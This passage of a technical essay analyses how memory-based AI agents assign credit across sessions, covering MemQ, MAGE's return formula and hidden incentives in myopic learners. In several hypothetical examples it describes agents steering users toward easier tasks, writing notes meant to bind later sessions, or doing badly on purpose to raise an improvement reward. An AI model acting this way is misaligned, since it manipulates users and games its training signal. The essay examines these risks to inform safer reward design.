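MemQ follows the links back at most four steps from a retrieved memory. If several paths lead to the same ancestor, it averages their contributions. It also caps the size of each change.

γ and λ appear together in the weight, but Liao and colleagues prove that if the algorithm keeps replaying a fixed set of events, each memory's value settles at a level that depends on γ but not on λ. In a chain, that level is the reward of the task that used the memory, plus γ times the reward of the task that used its child, plus γ² times the reward of the task that used its grandchild, and so on. Suppose the tasks that used memories 1, 2 and 3 earned 0, 0 and 1, and nothing has used memory 4, whose value stays fixed at 0. With γ at 0.5, the values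 of the first three memories settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With γ at 0, they settle at 0, 0 and 1. So γ sets the planning horizon, which is counted in links instead of sessions, and λ affects only how the values reach their final levels.

### What the ablations found

Liao and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the system on tasks that it hadn't used to build its memory. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (programming problems), BFCL (choosing and calling software functions) and DSBench (data analysis). The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell with each part removed.

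| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | γ = 0 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 35 | −5.72 | −8.57 |
| BFCL | 100 | −2.43 | −4.41 |
| DSBench | 116 | −3.73 | −4.88 |

Setting γ to zero removes both the bootstrapping and the credit to ancestors, which turns MemQ's update into MemRL's. Setting λ to zero removes only the credit to ancestors. Surprisingly, this hurt performance more on every benchmark, so bootstrapping alone was worse than no credit for the future. The two settings differed by only one or two held-out tasks per benchmark, which could be luck. But the order was the same on DSBench's 350 training tasks, where performance dropped by 3.52 points with γ at zero and 5.71 points with λ at zero.

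One possible reason is that the bootstrapped value contains little information at first. When MemQ calculates the error, no task has used the new memory yet, so its value is the average of its parents' values. With a single parent, the error reduces to R − (1 − γ)·Q(m), which doesn't depend on how useful the new memory turns out to be. That information can arrive later if subsequent errors travel back along the links, which requires λ above zero, or if the algorithm recalculates old errors using the new memory's updated value. The proof assumes such recalculation, but it is unclear from the published algorithm whether the system does it.

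The best discount depended on the benchmark. These tests measured success on the training tasks:

- On LiveCodeBench, with λ at 0.95, success peaked at about 63% near a γ of 0.5 and fell to about 56% at 0.9.
- On BFCL, the best range was 0.8 to 1.0, with about 76% compared with 73% at zero.
- On DSBench, with λ at 0.7, discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 tied at 68.86%, ahead of 65.05% at 0.3.

The drop on LiveCodeBench probably comes from passing credit to distant ancestors, because the drop largely disappeared when Liao and colleagues lowered λ to 0.3. With γ at 0.9, an ancestor four links back gets 53% of the full update when λ is 0.95, but only about 0.5% when λ is 0.3.

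Intermediate values of λ did best on BFCL and DSBench. On LiveCodeBench, with γ at 0.3, a λ of 0.3 scored highest (about 65.8%) and 0.9 scored lowest (about 59.5%). But the main LiveCodeBench experiment used the same γ with a λ of 0.95 and reached 64.76%, so differences of a few points between settings may be mostly noise. In the main experiments, γλ was always between 0.28 and 0.50, so a parent got at most half the credit of its child, and an ancestor four links back got at most about 6%.

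As in LaMer, lengthening the horizon helped up to a point and then added noise, so a designer trying to avoid the bias from truncated credit can make the horizon too long.

### Small gains on new tasks

Across five benchmarks that involve writing code or using software, MemQ solved 56.17% of held-out tasks. MemP, the best competing system on average, solved 53.65%, and MemRL solved 53.18%.

| Benchmark | No memory | MemRL | Best competing system | MemQ |
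|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifelongAgentBench | 66.89 | 74.44 | 74.44 (MemRL) | 74.67 |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.76 | 45.71 | 50.48 (similarity search) | 51.43 |
| BFCL | 56.71 | 60.07 | 61.39 (MemP) | 62.38 |
| DSBench | 43.97 | 42.53 | 45.40 (Mem0) | 47.70 |
| AutomationBench | 30.28 | 43.17 | 43.17 (MemRL) | 44.69 |

MemQ came first on all five benchmarks, but it led the best competitor on each by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. On LiveCodeBench, simply retrieving the most similar memories trailed MemQ by about a third of one problem.

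MemQ's lead was larger on the training tasks, where it ended at 71.50% and MemRL at 67.27%. But the agents had gone through those tasks 10 to 40 times, so they could retrieve memories of earlier attempts at the same task, much like LaMer's agents. The held-out results are better evidence that a chain of memories helps with new tasks.

Passing credit along a chain of memories can help only if later tasks use what earlier ones produced. On held-out questions from three multiple-choice sets, MemQ beat the best competitor by only 0.19, 0.83 and 0.84 points. Liao and colleagues suggest that these questions are largely self-contained, so a procedure learned on one is of little use on the next. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, MemQ reached 98.52% on questions it had already practised but only 61.67% on new ones. MemRL shows a similar pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions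 have little in common. It scored 60.6%, no better than the 61.0% scored by a version that learned only from earlier attempts at the same question.

### Retrieved does not mean useful

MemQ's links record which memories were in the model's context, but this is weak evidence that those memories contributed anything. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 attempts at software tasks by agents with three other memory systems. Most of the memories the agents received were irrelevant, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. The outcome of the task was also a poor guide to whether a memory had helped, since 23.2% of the attempts that benefited from memory still failed.

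Every retrieved memory shares the reward, so a useless one can gain a high value by being retrieved alongside useful ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call this the "memory-reward trap". Suppose a memory has no effect, and the tasks it might be retrieved for succeed half the time. If the system usually retrieves it with a good memory, and those tasks succeed 80% of the time, its value approaches 0.8 and the system retrieves it more often.

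More data doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error of such a value is the square of a fixed bias plus a noise term that shrinks with each retrieval. When they made the agent test rarely used memories more often, more memories got feedback, but the agent did worse at its tasks. Their own system instead limits the store to four memories per task, two from successes and two from failures, and replaces them as new attempts come in.

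The trap also makes the learned values harder to interpret. In MemQ's AutomationBench runs, the success rate rose from 16.7% when the top-ranked memory's value was in the lowest range to 91.5% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. Good memories would produce this pattern, but so would easy tasks, because a memory retrieved only for easy tasks gets a high value even if it doesn't help.

Passing credit back could make the problem worse, because a useless memory's parents get credit too. Suppose the system retrieves five memories per task, every memory has five parents, and no two memories share an ancestor. With γλ at 0.4, one outcome updates the 5 retrieved memories at full weight, 25 parents at 0.4 and 125 grandparents at 0.16. The grandparents' combined weight is 20, four times that of the retrieved memories. In practice, memories often share ancestors and MemQ averages the contributions to each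 ancestor, so the imbalance is smaller. The remaining imbalance may help explain why strong credit to distant ancestors lowered success on LiveCodeBench.

### The system learns what to read, not what to write

Neither MemRL nor MemQ trains a writer, because both freeze the model that turns an attempt into a memory. Liao and colleagues describe the choice of what to retrieve as the only policy that MemQ optimises. A γ of 0.9 therefore sets the planning horizon of the retrieval policy and gives the writer no incentive to write memories that will help later.

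The memories in the model's context influence what it does, and so indirectly what it later stores. Suppose one memory is a quick fix that works 70% of the time and leaves nothing worth storing. Another is a methodical procedure that works 60% of the time but leads to a memory that helps a later task succeed 80% of the time. MemRL ranks the quick fix higher, at 0.7 to 0.6. With γ at 0.5, and counting no further than that later task, MemQ's values settle at 0.7 for the quick fix and 0.6 + 0.5·0.8 = 1.0 for the procedure. MemQ therefore ranks the procedure higher, and the store gradually fills with memories that come from methodical work, although the writer itself hasn't changed.

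MemQ's results are therefore evidence that credit from later tasks helps an agent choose among its notes. They don't show that the same credit would teach a model to write better notes, or that a model trained to write them would plan several sessions ahead.

A developer could close this gap by using the values as a reward for training the writer. Xu and colleagues describe a similar method, Hindsight Memory-PRM, which estimates each entry's contribution from retrieval logs, citations in the answers, and tests that delete the entry and ask the question again. It then passes the credit back through earlier versions of the entry and trains a memory manager on the result. With a reward like this, the rule for passing credit back would help set the writer's planning horizon.

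### When notes can change which tasks arrive

Liao and colleagues build MemQ on a formal model whose state has two parts, the memory store and the current task. The memory store depends on what the agent does, but each new task comes from a fixed distribution that neither the agent's actions nor its memory can affect. They say this assumption fits benchmarks, independent user queries and tasks that someone else schedules. It holds by construction in their experiments, which draw shuffled tasks from a fixed set.

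The idea of separating what an agent can affect from what it can't predates memory systems for language models. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that if the reward also splits into these two parts, an agent can ignore the part it can't affect and still find the best policy. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) studies problems in which each outside input is independent of the agent's action. A typical example is a shop that decides how much stock to order but can't influence how much its customers want.

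Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that, under this assumption, a developer can record one stream of inputs and replay it to evaluate any policy, because the agent "cannot manipulate future randomness". With a memory system, the developer would still have to rerun the model, because nobody knows in advance how it will respond to a different memory. But every policy would face the same tasks, so the comparison would be fair.

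In live use, notes can affect which tasks arrive. If an assistant retrieves a note that it handles spreadsheets badly and warns the user, the user may stop bringing spreadsheets. A recording of that user's requests contains only those made under the old notes, so replaying it would miss any effect that new notes have on later requests.

The assumption also rules out one way for a memory to earn credit. If the tasks are independent of memory, a memory can raise later rewards only by leading to better memories. Once that independence fails, it can also do so by making later tasks easier. Suppose a coding assistant can retrieve one of two memories:

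- A thorough procedure gives a 70% chance of success on the current task. The user's next task is then a hard one, with a 50% chance of success.
- A note that recommends small requests gives only a 60% chance on the current task, because the assistant spends effort on persuading the user. The next task is then an easy one, with a 90% chance of success.

MemRL counts only the current task, so it gives the procedure a higher value than the steering note. Suppose the system retrieves the memory from the first task for the second one. If we count no further than the second task, MemQ's values settle at 0.7 + 0.5γ for the procedure and 0.6 + 0.9γ for the steering note. The steering note has the higher value whenever γ is above 0.25, as it is in all of MemQ's published settings.

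But if the second task doesn't retrieve the new memory, no link connects the two tasks, and the steering note gets no credit for the easier task. A cross-session discount would give it credit whether or not the task retrieved the memory. MemQ's links therefore remove some of the incentive to steer users, although nobody designed them for this, and the experiments can't show how much of the incentive remains.

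Learning also becomes less stable. Zhang and colleagues prove that MemRL's values converge on average to the true expected rewards, but the proof assumes a frozen model and a fixed distribution of tasks. If retrieving different memories changes the tasks, the expected rewards change as the system learns. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this kind of feedback, in which deploying a policy changes the environment's rewards and its responses to actions. It proves that repeated retraining still converges to a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly with the policy's behaviour and the training includes a term that discourages extreme policies. A stable policy can still be bad for the user. For example, retraining might settle on a policy that has taught users to ask only for small fixes.

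*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to environments that adjust slowly, so that current conditions depend on both the current policy and what came before. This setting is closer to that of an assistant with a memory store, whose user's habits might shift over weeks as notes accumulate. A developer who checked the assistant after one session could miss most of the effect.

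## A reward limited to the next session, and how it can reach further

If a writer's notes can change what a user asks for over several weeks, a developer may not want the writer to plan that far ahead. The simplest proposal is to reward each note only for how well the next session goes. This limits the planning horizon to one session only if the next session's score excludes any reward for the notes written in that session.

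### The strict rule and the chained rule

As before, rₙ is the task reward of session n. Under the strict rule, a write in session n earns only rₙ₊₁, so the evaluation window is one session. In the earlier example, note A (worth 3 in the next session only) therefore earns 3, while note B (worth 1 in each of the next six) earns 1.

The strict rule rewards a write in session n for how well session n+1 does its task, not for the notes session n+1 leaves. If those notes are bad, session n+2 goes badly and training penalises the writes in session n+1, but the credit for session n stays the same. The horizon therefore stays at one session, even though the reward for session n depends on session n+1, whose reward depends on session n+2, and so on.

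Now suppose the developer gives every session a total score, which adds its task reward to the reward for its notes, and pays each write a share b of the next session's total. This is the chained rule. If Sₙ is the total score of session n, then

Sₙ = rₙ + b·Sₙ₊₁

The formula mentions only one later session, but Sₙ₊₁ contains b·Sₙ₊₂, which contains b·Sₙ₊₃. Substituting each into the one before, a write in session n earns

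b·Sₙ₊₁ = b·rₙ₊₁ + b²·rₙ₊₂ + b³·rₙ₊₃ + …

A reward k sessions ahead therefore has weight bᵏ, just as it would under a cross-session discount. Dividing the credits by the common factor b gives the same scores as that discount did, so with b at 0.8, note B scores 3.69 to note A's 3.

Chaining also corrects some of the strict rule's mistakes. The note about skipping tests gains 2 in the next session and loses 1 in each of the following five. It receives +2 under the strict rule, but −0.69 on the same scale under the chained rule with b at 0.8, so chained training discourages it. A developer who chooses the strict rule to prevent long-term steering has to accept some notes like this.

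The horizon becomes unlimited because the formula for the total is recursive. If the developer instead rewards session n for the next session's task plus the next session's strict memory reward, the credit is rₙ₊₁ + rₙ₊₂ and the horizon is exactly two sessions.

The developer could also try to break the chain by rewarding session n+1 only for the difference its own notes make. Note B is in the store with or without those notes, so its later benefits cancel out and note A again earns the higher reward. But the chain still works for notes that improve other notes. Suppose session n leaves a template for bug reports that does nothing for the next session's task but makes that session's notes worth 2 more points in session n+2. The template earns nothing under the strict rule, but it earns a reward under this one because it raises session n+1's memory reward.

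Lowering the share for one session doesn't shorten that session's horizon either. If session n gets a share of 0.1 and all later sessions get 0.8, the weights for a write in session n are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on. They are smaller but fade at the same rate, so B still beats A. The later sessions' shares determine how quickly the weights fade, and a share of zero in session n+1 would give every session after it zero weight. Millner (2016) similarly finds that, in economic models where generations differ in how much they value their descendants' wellbeing, all generations agree on the long-run discount rate.

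### Counting the same reward several times

A developer might also reward each session with the discounted totals of all later sessions, not just the next one:

Tₙ = rₙ + g·Tₙ₊₁ + g²·Tₙ₊₂ + g³·Tₙ₊₃ + …

Each session's total already includes credit for the sessions after it, so the reward of session n+2 reaches session n both directly, with weight g², and through the total of session n+1, with weight g·g. Its full weight is therefore 2g², rather than the g² of ordinary discounting.

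In general, credit from k sessions ahead can stop at or skip each of the k − 1 sessions in between. That gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ routes, each with weight gᵏ, so the full weight is

2ᵏ⁻¹·gᵏ = g·(2g)ᵏ⁻¹

Each session's reward has 2g times the weight of the previous session's. If g is below one half, later sessions count for less. If g is one half, all later sessions count equally. If g is above one half, later sessions count for more, so the writer is rewarded more for helping the sixth session than for helping the next one.

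Even if the formula includes only the totals of the next two sessions, the weights on later sessions never reach zero. The number of routes then follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and the weights grow in the long run if g is above about 0.62.

The table compares these rules after scaling the weights so that the next session always counts as 1.

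| How a write earns credit | Weight two sessions ahead | Weight six sessions ahead | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next session's task reward (strict) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Next session's total, b = 0.8 (chained) | 0.8 | 0.33 | 3 | 3.69 |
| All later totals, g = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 3 | 3.69 |
| All later totals, g = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| All later totals, g = 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.49 | 3 | 9.93 |
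| Next two totals, g = 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 3 | 6.41 |

A developer who sets g to 0.4 probably wants a short horizon. With ordinary discounting, that setting would favour A by 3 to 1.66, but here it has the same effect as a discount of 0.8 and favours B.

### The formula in MAGE

The return printed in *MAGE*, from March 2026, has this form. Like LaMer, MAGE uses three attempts with reflections in between and a discount of 0.6. LaMer's formula adds each later attempt's own reward once, but MAGE's adds each later attempt's full return. Read literally, for an action in the first attempt, MAGE's formula gives the three attempts weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.72, so the third counts for more than the second. LaMer's weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.36.

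MAGE also changes the reward. Each attempt earns its improvement on the one before, and the first attempt earns its own result. A success is worth 10 and a failure −10, apart from small penalties for invalid actions and long answers. The table shows the credit for the first attempt in two series, ignoring those penalties and the discount within attempts:

| Series | Improvements | Each later reward added once | Formula read literally |
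|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, success, success | −10, +20, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Failure, failure, success | −10, 0, +20 | −2.8 | 4.4 |

Under the literal formula, the first attempt gets a higher reward if success comes on the third attempt than if it comes on the second. Training would then encourage delaying success.

The extra counting is probably a notation error. *MAGE* introduces its formula as inspired by LaMer's, and according to its code repository, the software also builds on LaMer's. The stated objective is also the reward of the final attempt. If each improvement is counted once, without a discount, the earlier results cancel out and only the final reward remains. The formula as written can't produce this result for the first attempt, whatever the discount. Only the code that calculates the return could confirm whether the notation is wrong.

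Even the likelier reading doesn't quite match the stated objective. With a discount of 0.6, an action in the first attempt gets credit for the first attempt's result with a weight of 0.4, the second's with 0.24 and the third's with 0.36. An early success therefore still counts, although the paper describes the model as having no incentive to do well in its first two attempts.

MAGE did well in its own tests, using the same 4-billion-parameter model as LaMer:

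| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

Kuhn poker is a simplified game with three cards, and 65.6% is the theoretical maximum against the opponent used. In both games, MAGE trained against a range of opponents with fixed strategies, so reflections could help the model learn an opponent's weaknesses but couldn't change how the opponent played.

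On Webshop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth, although training had used only three attempts. The main measure counts a task as solved once any attempt succeeds, so it can't fall as attempts are added. But the other methods also had extra attempts and gained less from them.

It is less clear that the improvement reward caused these results. Replacing it with each attempt's own result, as in LaMer, lowered ALFWorld success only from 91.4% to 89.8%. On Webshop, the LaMer-style reward brought a gain of just 0.8 percentage points over successive attempts, but Jiang and colleagues found a gain of 21 points over three attempts with that kind of reward. The two studies used different settings (MAGE let the model reason at length before acting, for example), so something other than the reward may have limited the gain in the LaMer-style run. None of the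 experiments tested the effect of counting later attempts more than once.

Rewarding improvement would be risky under a one-session limit. If a write in session n earned rₙ₊₁ − rₙ, the model could raise that reward by doing badly in session n. Even if the session also earned its own task reward, rₙ, the two rₙ terms would cancel, and the model would still have no reason to do the current task well.

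### A successor's consumption and a successor's welfare

Economists have studied the same distinction in families. In *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974), Robert Barro considered a government that borrows money to give to people now and leaves later generations to pay the taxes. People who expect to die before the taxes are due might feel richer and spend more. Barro showed that their limited lifespans make no difference if transfers, such as bequests, link each generation to the next. Parents can save what the government gives them and pass it on to their children, who can use it to pay the tax.

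Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, express Barro's assumption as a formula in which a generation's welfare depends on its own consumption and its immediate successor's welfare. The child's welfare depends in turn on the grandchild's, so the whole family behaves like one person who lives forever. This is the chained rule, with consumption in place of task reward and welfare in place of the total score. The strict rule corresponds to a parent who values only the child's consumption, so the parent's concern stops after one generation.

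*Discounting and Future Selves* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 2002) gives a general method for converting weights on welfare into weights on consumption. If each generation puts weight a on the next generation's welfare and none on anyone later, consumption k generations ahead gets weight aᵏ. If each generation puts weights of a, a², a³ and so on directly on the welfare of every later generation, consumption k generations ahead gets weight ½(2a)ᵏ. This equals g·(2g)ᵏ⁻¹ with a in place of g. At a = ½, every future generation's consumption counts equally. Sáez-Martí and Weibull note that this case is biologically relevant because one half is also the genetic kinship between parent and child.

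The result is a special case of a model that Phelps and Pollak used in 1968 to study national saving. Their model gives the present generation's consumption a weight of 1 and consumption k generations ahead a weight of βδᵏ. The chained rule is the case β = 1, and counting all later totals is the case β = ½ with δ = 2g.

The conversion also works in reverse, but for the strict rule it requires some negative weights, which Sáez-Martí and Weibull call "spite". If a parent values only the child's consumption, the equivalent weights on welfare are positive for the child, negative for the grandchild, positive for the next generation, and so on. The child's welfare includes the grandchild's consumption, which this parent doesn't value, so the negative weight on the grandchild's welfare cancels it.

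Something like this spite can appear in a memory system. Suppose session n+1 can give up 1 point on its own task to write a note that brings 2 points in session n+2. The table shows how this affects the total score of session n+1 and the reward for writes in session n.

| Rule | Effect on session n+1's total | Effect on the reward for session n's writes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | +1 | −1 |
| Chained, b = 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.48 |
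| All later totals, g = 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.24 |

Under the strict rule, training encourages session n+1 to write the note. But it also encourages session n to leave an instruction such as "skip the notes and get on with the task", because time that session n+1 spends on notes lowers its score, which is the only score session n gets credit for.

Under the chained rule, sessions n and n+1 have the same incentive for how many notes session n+1 takes, because the reward for session n's writes is a fixed share of session n+1's total. If the developer counts all later totals, the incentives conflict in the opposite direction, and session n earns credit for telling session n+1 to take more notes than session n+1's own score would justify.

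In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici (2017) explain this kind of disagreement with the example of a grandmother, her son and her granddaughter. The grandmother values the granddaughter's welfare both directly and because it contributes to her son's welfare. She therefore wants her son to pass on more money than he wants to, although in his place she would keep as much as he does. Galperti and Strulovici prove that such conflicts are unavoidable if every generation has the same preferences and directly values the welfare of both the next generation and some later one. The equivalent risk for a developer is that a writer will leave notes meant to bind later sessions.

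Bernheim and Bagwell object to Barro's model because real families form networks. Two unrelated people can have grandchildren in common, so chains of transfers link much of the population. They show that under Barro's assumptions, government redistribution of money would have no real effect, and even taxes on work wouldn't change behaviour. Since these results are plainly false, they conclude that the world isn't even approximately made up of families of the kind Barro assumes.

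That is a good objection to the model as a description of people, but a trainer can apply the chained rule exactly. The network structure matters in training because several sessions may share one memory store. If two sessions run in parallel in every round, and each write earns a share b of both totals in the next round, credit from a session k rounds ahead can pass through either session in each round in between. It therefore has 2ᵏ⁻¹ routes and a total weight of b·(2b)ᵏ⁻¹. With b at 0.8, the weights grow from 0.8 to 1.28 to 2.05, even though the rule uses only the next round's totals. Giving each write a share of the average of the two totals, instead of a share of both, prevents this growth.

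### An estimate added at the time limit

A trainer can also turn the strict rule into a chained one through the learning algorithm, without changing the reward formula. Algorithms that use bootstrapping train towards a target of

target = reward + γ·V(next state)

where V is the learned estimate of future value. When a task really ends, the target is just the reward. When the trainer stops a run because of a time limit, the task could have continued, so it isn't obvious whether to include the estimate.

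Pardo and colleagues argue for including the estimate if the agent is meant to do well beyond the time limit. They tested this in a grid with two goals, one worth more than the other. With the estimate included at the limit, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal from everywhere, which is the right behavior when time is unlimited. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change in simulated walking robots, and lists it as a factor that researchers often overlook or leave undocumented.

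This default is helpful elsewhere, but it can let value from later sessions get past a one-session limit on memory. Suppose the trainer runs sessions in pairs, where the model writes notes in the first session and the trainer scores the second session's task and then stops. If the software treats the stop as a time limit, it adds γ·V for the memory store at that point. As long as each pair starts with a store left by earlier pairs, the estimate V can learn what notes of different ages are worth. V then follows the same equation as Sₙ, with γ in place of b. At γ = 0.8, training favours note B, even though no run lasts more than two sessions.

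Removing the estimate at the limit may not be enough to exclude value from beyond it. Pardo and colleagues found that when their agent had no information about the remaining time, squares too far away to reach in time still affected its value estimates. In their grid, this effect was too weak for the agent to learn the policy for unlimited time.

The same can happen with pairs of sessions. A given store might appear at the start of either session in a pair, and the correct estimate differs between them. In the first session it should include the next session's reward, and in the second it should not. If the estimate has no information about which session it is in, and both are equally common, it learns the average:

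V = r + ½·V(next store)

A write in the first session then gets credit with weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Note A still scores higher than note B, by 3 to 1.97, but the horizon is no longer one session. With runs of four sessions, the factor between successive weights rises from one half to three quarters, and B scores higher, by 3.29 to 3. Simply adding up the rewards from the three sessions after the write would give a tie. Including the number of remaining sessions as an input to the estimate fixes this. GRPO avoids the problem because it compares attempts directly and doesn't learn an estimate of future value.

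### When the strict rule holds

Under the strict rule, the reward for a write in session n must not depend on any result, actual or predicted, from after session n+1. In practice, this requires four things:

1. The score for session n+1 covers only its task. It contains no reward for that session's notes, and the grader doesn't judge how useful they will be later.
2. The trainer fixes that score before session n+2 begins. If a user rates session n+1 a week later, the rating may reflect what happened in between.
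3. The algorithm credits rₙ₊₁ to the writes in session n separately. Many algorithms instead add up every reward that arrives after an action. The reward for session n+1's notes is rₙ₊₂, so adding it to session n's credit would extend the horizon even if each memory reward is strict on its own.
4. The trainer adds no estimate of later value at the end of session n+1, and any estimate used before then has information about where the credit ends.

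A developer can partly check whether a rule strictly limits the reward to the next session by keeping the records of sessions n and n+1 fixed, changing the results of session n+2, and recalculating the credit. If the credit for a write in session n changes, the rule isn't strict. This test won't detect a grader's predictions or a learned estimate, since both can be set before session n+2 happens. To find those, the developer has to inspect the grader's instructions and retrain the estimate with different later results.

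These conditions limit only what the reward formula counts. A writer can still earn reward by making the next session's task easier, and it could still acquire a longer horizon from an outer loop or from correlations between its choices in different sessions.

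## A learner trained on immediate reward that invested in its own future

A learner trained only on immediate reward can still learn to give up reward now to do better later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned with content recommendation, where a system rewarded for predicting clicks can either improve its predictions or change its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training, and they tested which changes to the training algorithm make a learner pursue such an incentive.

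### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

At every step, the agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that move and on its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | +½ | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns ½ more at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. The discount factor is zero, so a move gets credit only for the reward at its own step. A short-sighted learner should therefore always defect, and Krueger and colleagues count frequent cooperation as failing the test.

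The agent's previous move works like a memory store with room for one entry. It is all that carries over to the next step, where it affects the reward, and the agent overwrites it every time. Cooperating is like ending a session by writing a handover note, which lowers today's score by half a point and raises tomorrow's by a full point. Unlike a model with a memory store, the agent can't read the entry, so it has to choose each move without knowing its last one.

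### Why plain policy-gradient learners defect

The basic agent had one parameter, which set its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm that makes a move more probable in proportion to the reward that follows. The agent almost always passed the test by defecting.

In Carlsmith's version of the game, the agent can take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that policy gradients don't reward the gift, because the update doesn't reinforce whatever policy led to a good starting position. He also describes a tempting argument for the opposite conclusion, that if giving up reward now brings more later, training will reinforce whatever habits lead to that trade. And he wonders whether, if an agent can't tell good days from bad ones, training might reinforce whatever it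 happened to do on the good ones.

The numbers suggest that it wouldn't, on average. Suppose half of all days begin with a gift, the agent cooperates half the time, and its expected reward is therefore 5.5:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Good day | 10 (4.5 above expected) | 11 (5.5 above) |
| Bad day | 0 (5.5 below) | 1 (4.5 below) |
| Average | 0.5 below | 0.5 above |

Bad days discourage cooperation more than good days reinforce it. This holds because good days are equally common for both moves, which is true when the agent draws each day's move independently from the same policy. Tang and colleagues' proof about the value already in a memory store relies on similar reasoning.

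### Copying the better learners over the worse

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and pauses after every interval of T steps. At each pause, it copies the parameters and settings of the best fifth of learners over those of the worst fifth, and slightly changes every learner's settings. In this test, a learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. Within each interval, the learners still trained with REINFORCE and a discount of zero.

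The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Learners in large populations often ended up cooperating, and cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

The two loops push in opposite directions even though both use the reward from a single step. Let q be a learner's probability of cooperating at the previous step and p its probability now. Then

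expected reward = q − ½p − ½

REINFORCE adjusts p and treats q as fixed, so lowering p always increases the expected reward. The outer loop compares whole learners, and one that cooperates often now (high p) probably also did so a step ago (high q). If p and q are equal, the expected reward is ½p − ½, which rises with cooperation.

A second test produced the same pattern without reinforcement learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the random variation in the other at the next step, so a worse prediction now made the next one easier. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but large populations with copying often did.

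Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could lead a learner trained on immediate reward to invest in its future. The first is selection over a longer period. A learner keeps roughly the same policy throughout an interval, so its later rewards include the returns on its earlier cooperation. The second is correlation between the present policy and the inherited state. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so its reward is probably higher.

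To isolate the first mechanism, they replaced the copying in the outer loop with a second REINFORCE learner. It adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one. This fits the payoffs, since cooperating at every step subtracts ½ from the reward each time and adds 1 for every step but the last. The net gain over T steps is therefore T/2 − 1, which is −½ for one step, zero for two, and positive for three or more.

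Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when T was one, which a longer selection period can't explain. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, until one switches to defecting. They follow the first two rounds of copying and say that the cycle repeats. Continuing under the same rules, with no other training, the defectors die out:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying |
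|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, +½ | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | defects, −½ | defects, +½ | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | defects, −½ | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | agent 3 over agent 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | agent 3 over agent 2 |
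| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | no difference |

A defector does better for one step by using up the benefit of its own earlier cooperation, then falls behind. But a single agent that switches to cooperating among defectors does no better. It earns −1 at first while the others earn −½, so the outer loop replaces it before it can benefit from cooperating. With such short intervals, cooperation spreads most easily if some learners already tend to cooperate at the start. Some did in the experiments, because each learner began with a random tendency to cooperate.

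### Correlation without an outer loop

To isolate the second mechanism, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with a discount of zero and no outer loop. The agent keeps a running average of the reward for each move. It chooses the move with the higher average 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

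In three of the five runs in the main results, the agent instead kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Ten of the full set of 30 runs ended this way, and in longer runs the behaviour lasted for 50,000 steps. But the researchers had given the agent an artificial memory of one defection that earned −½, and had set its initial previous move to "cooperate". Without a start like this, it always learned to defect.

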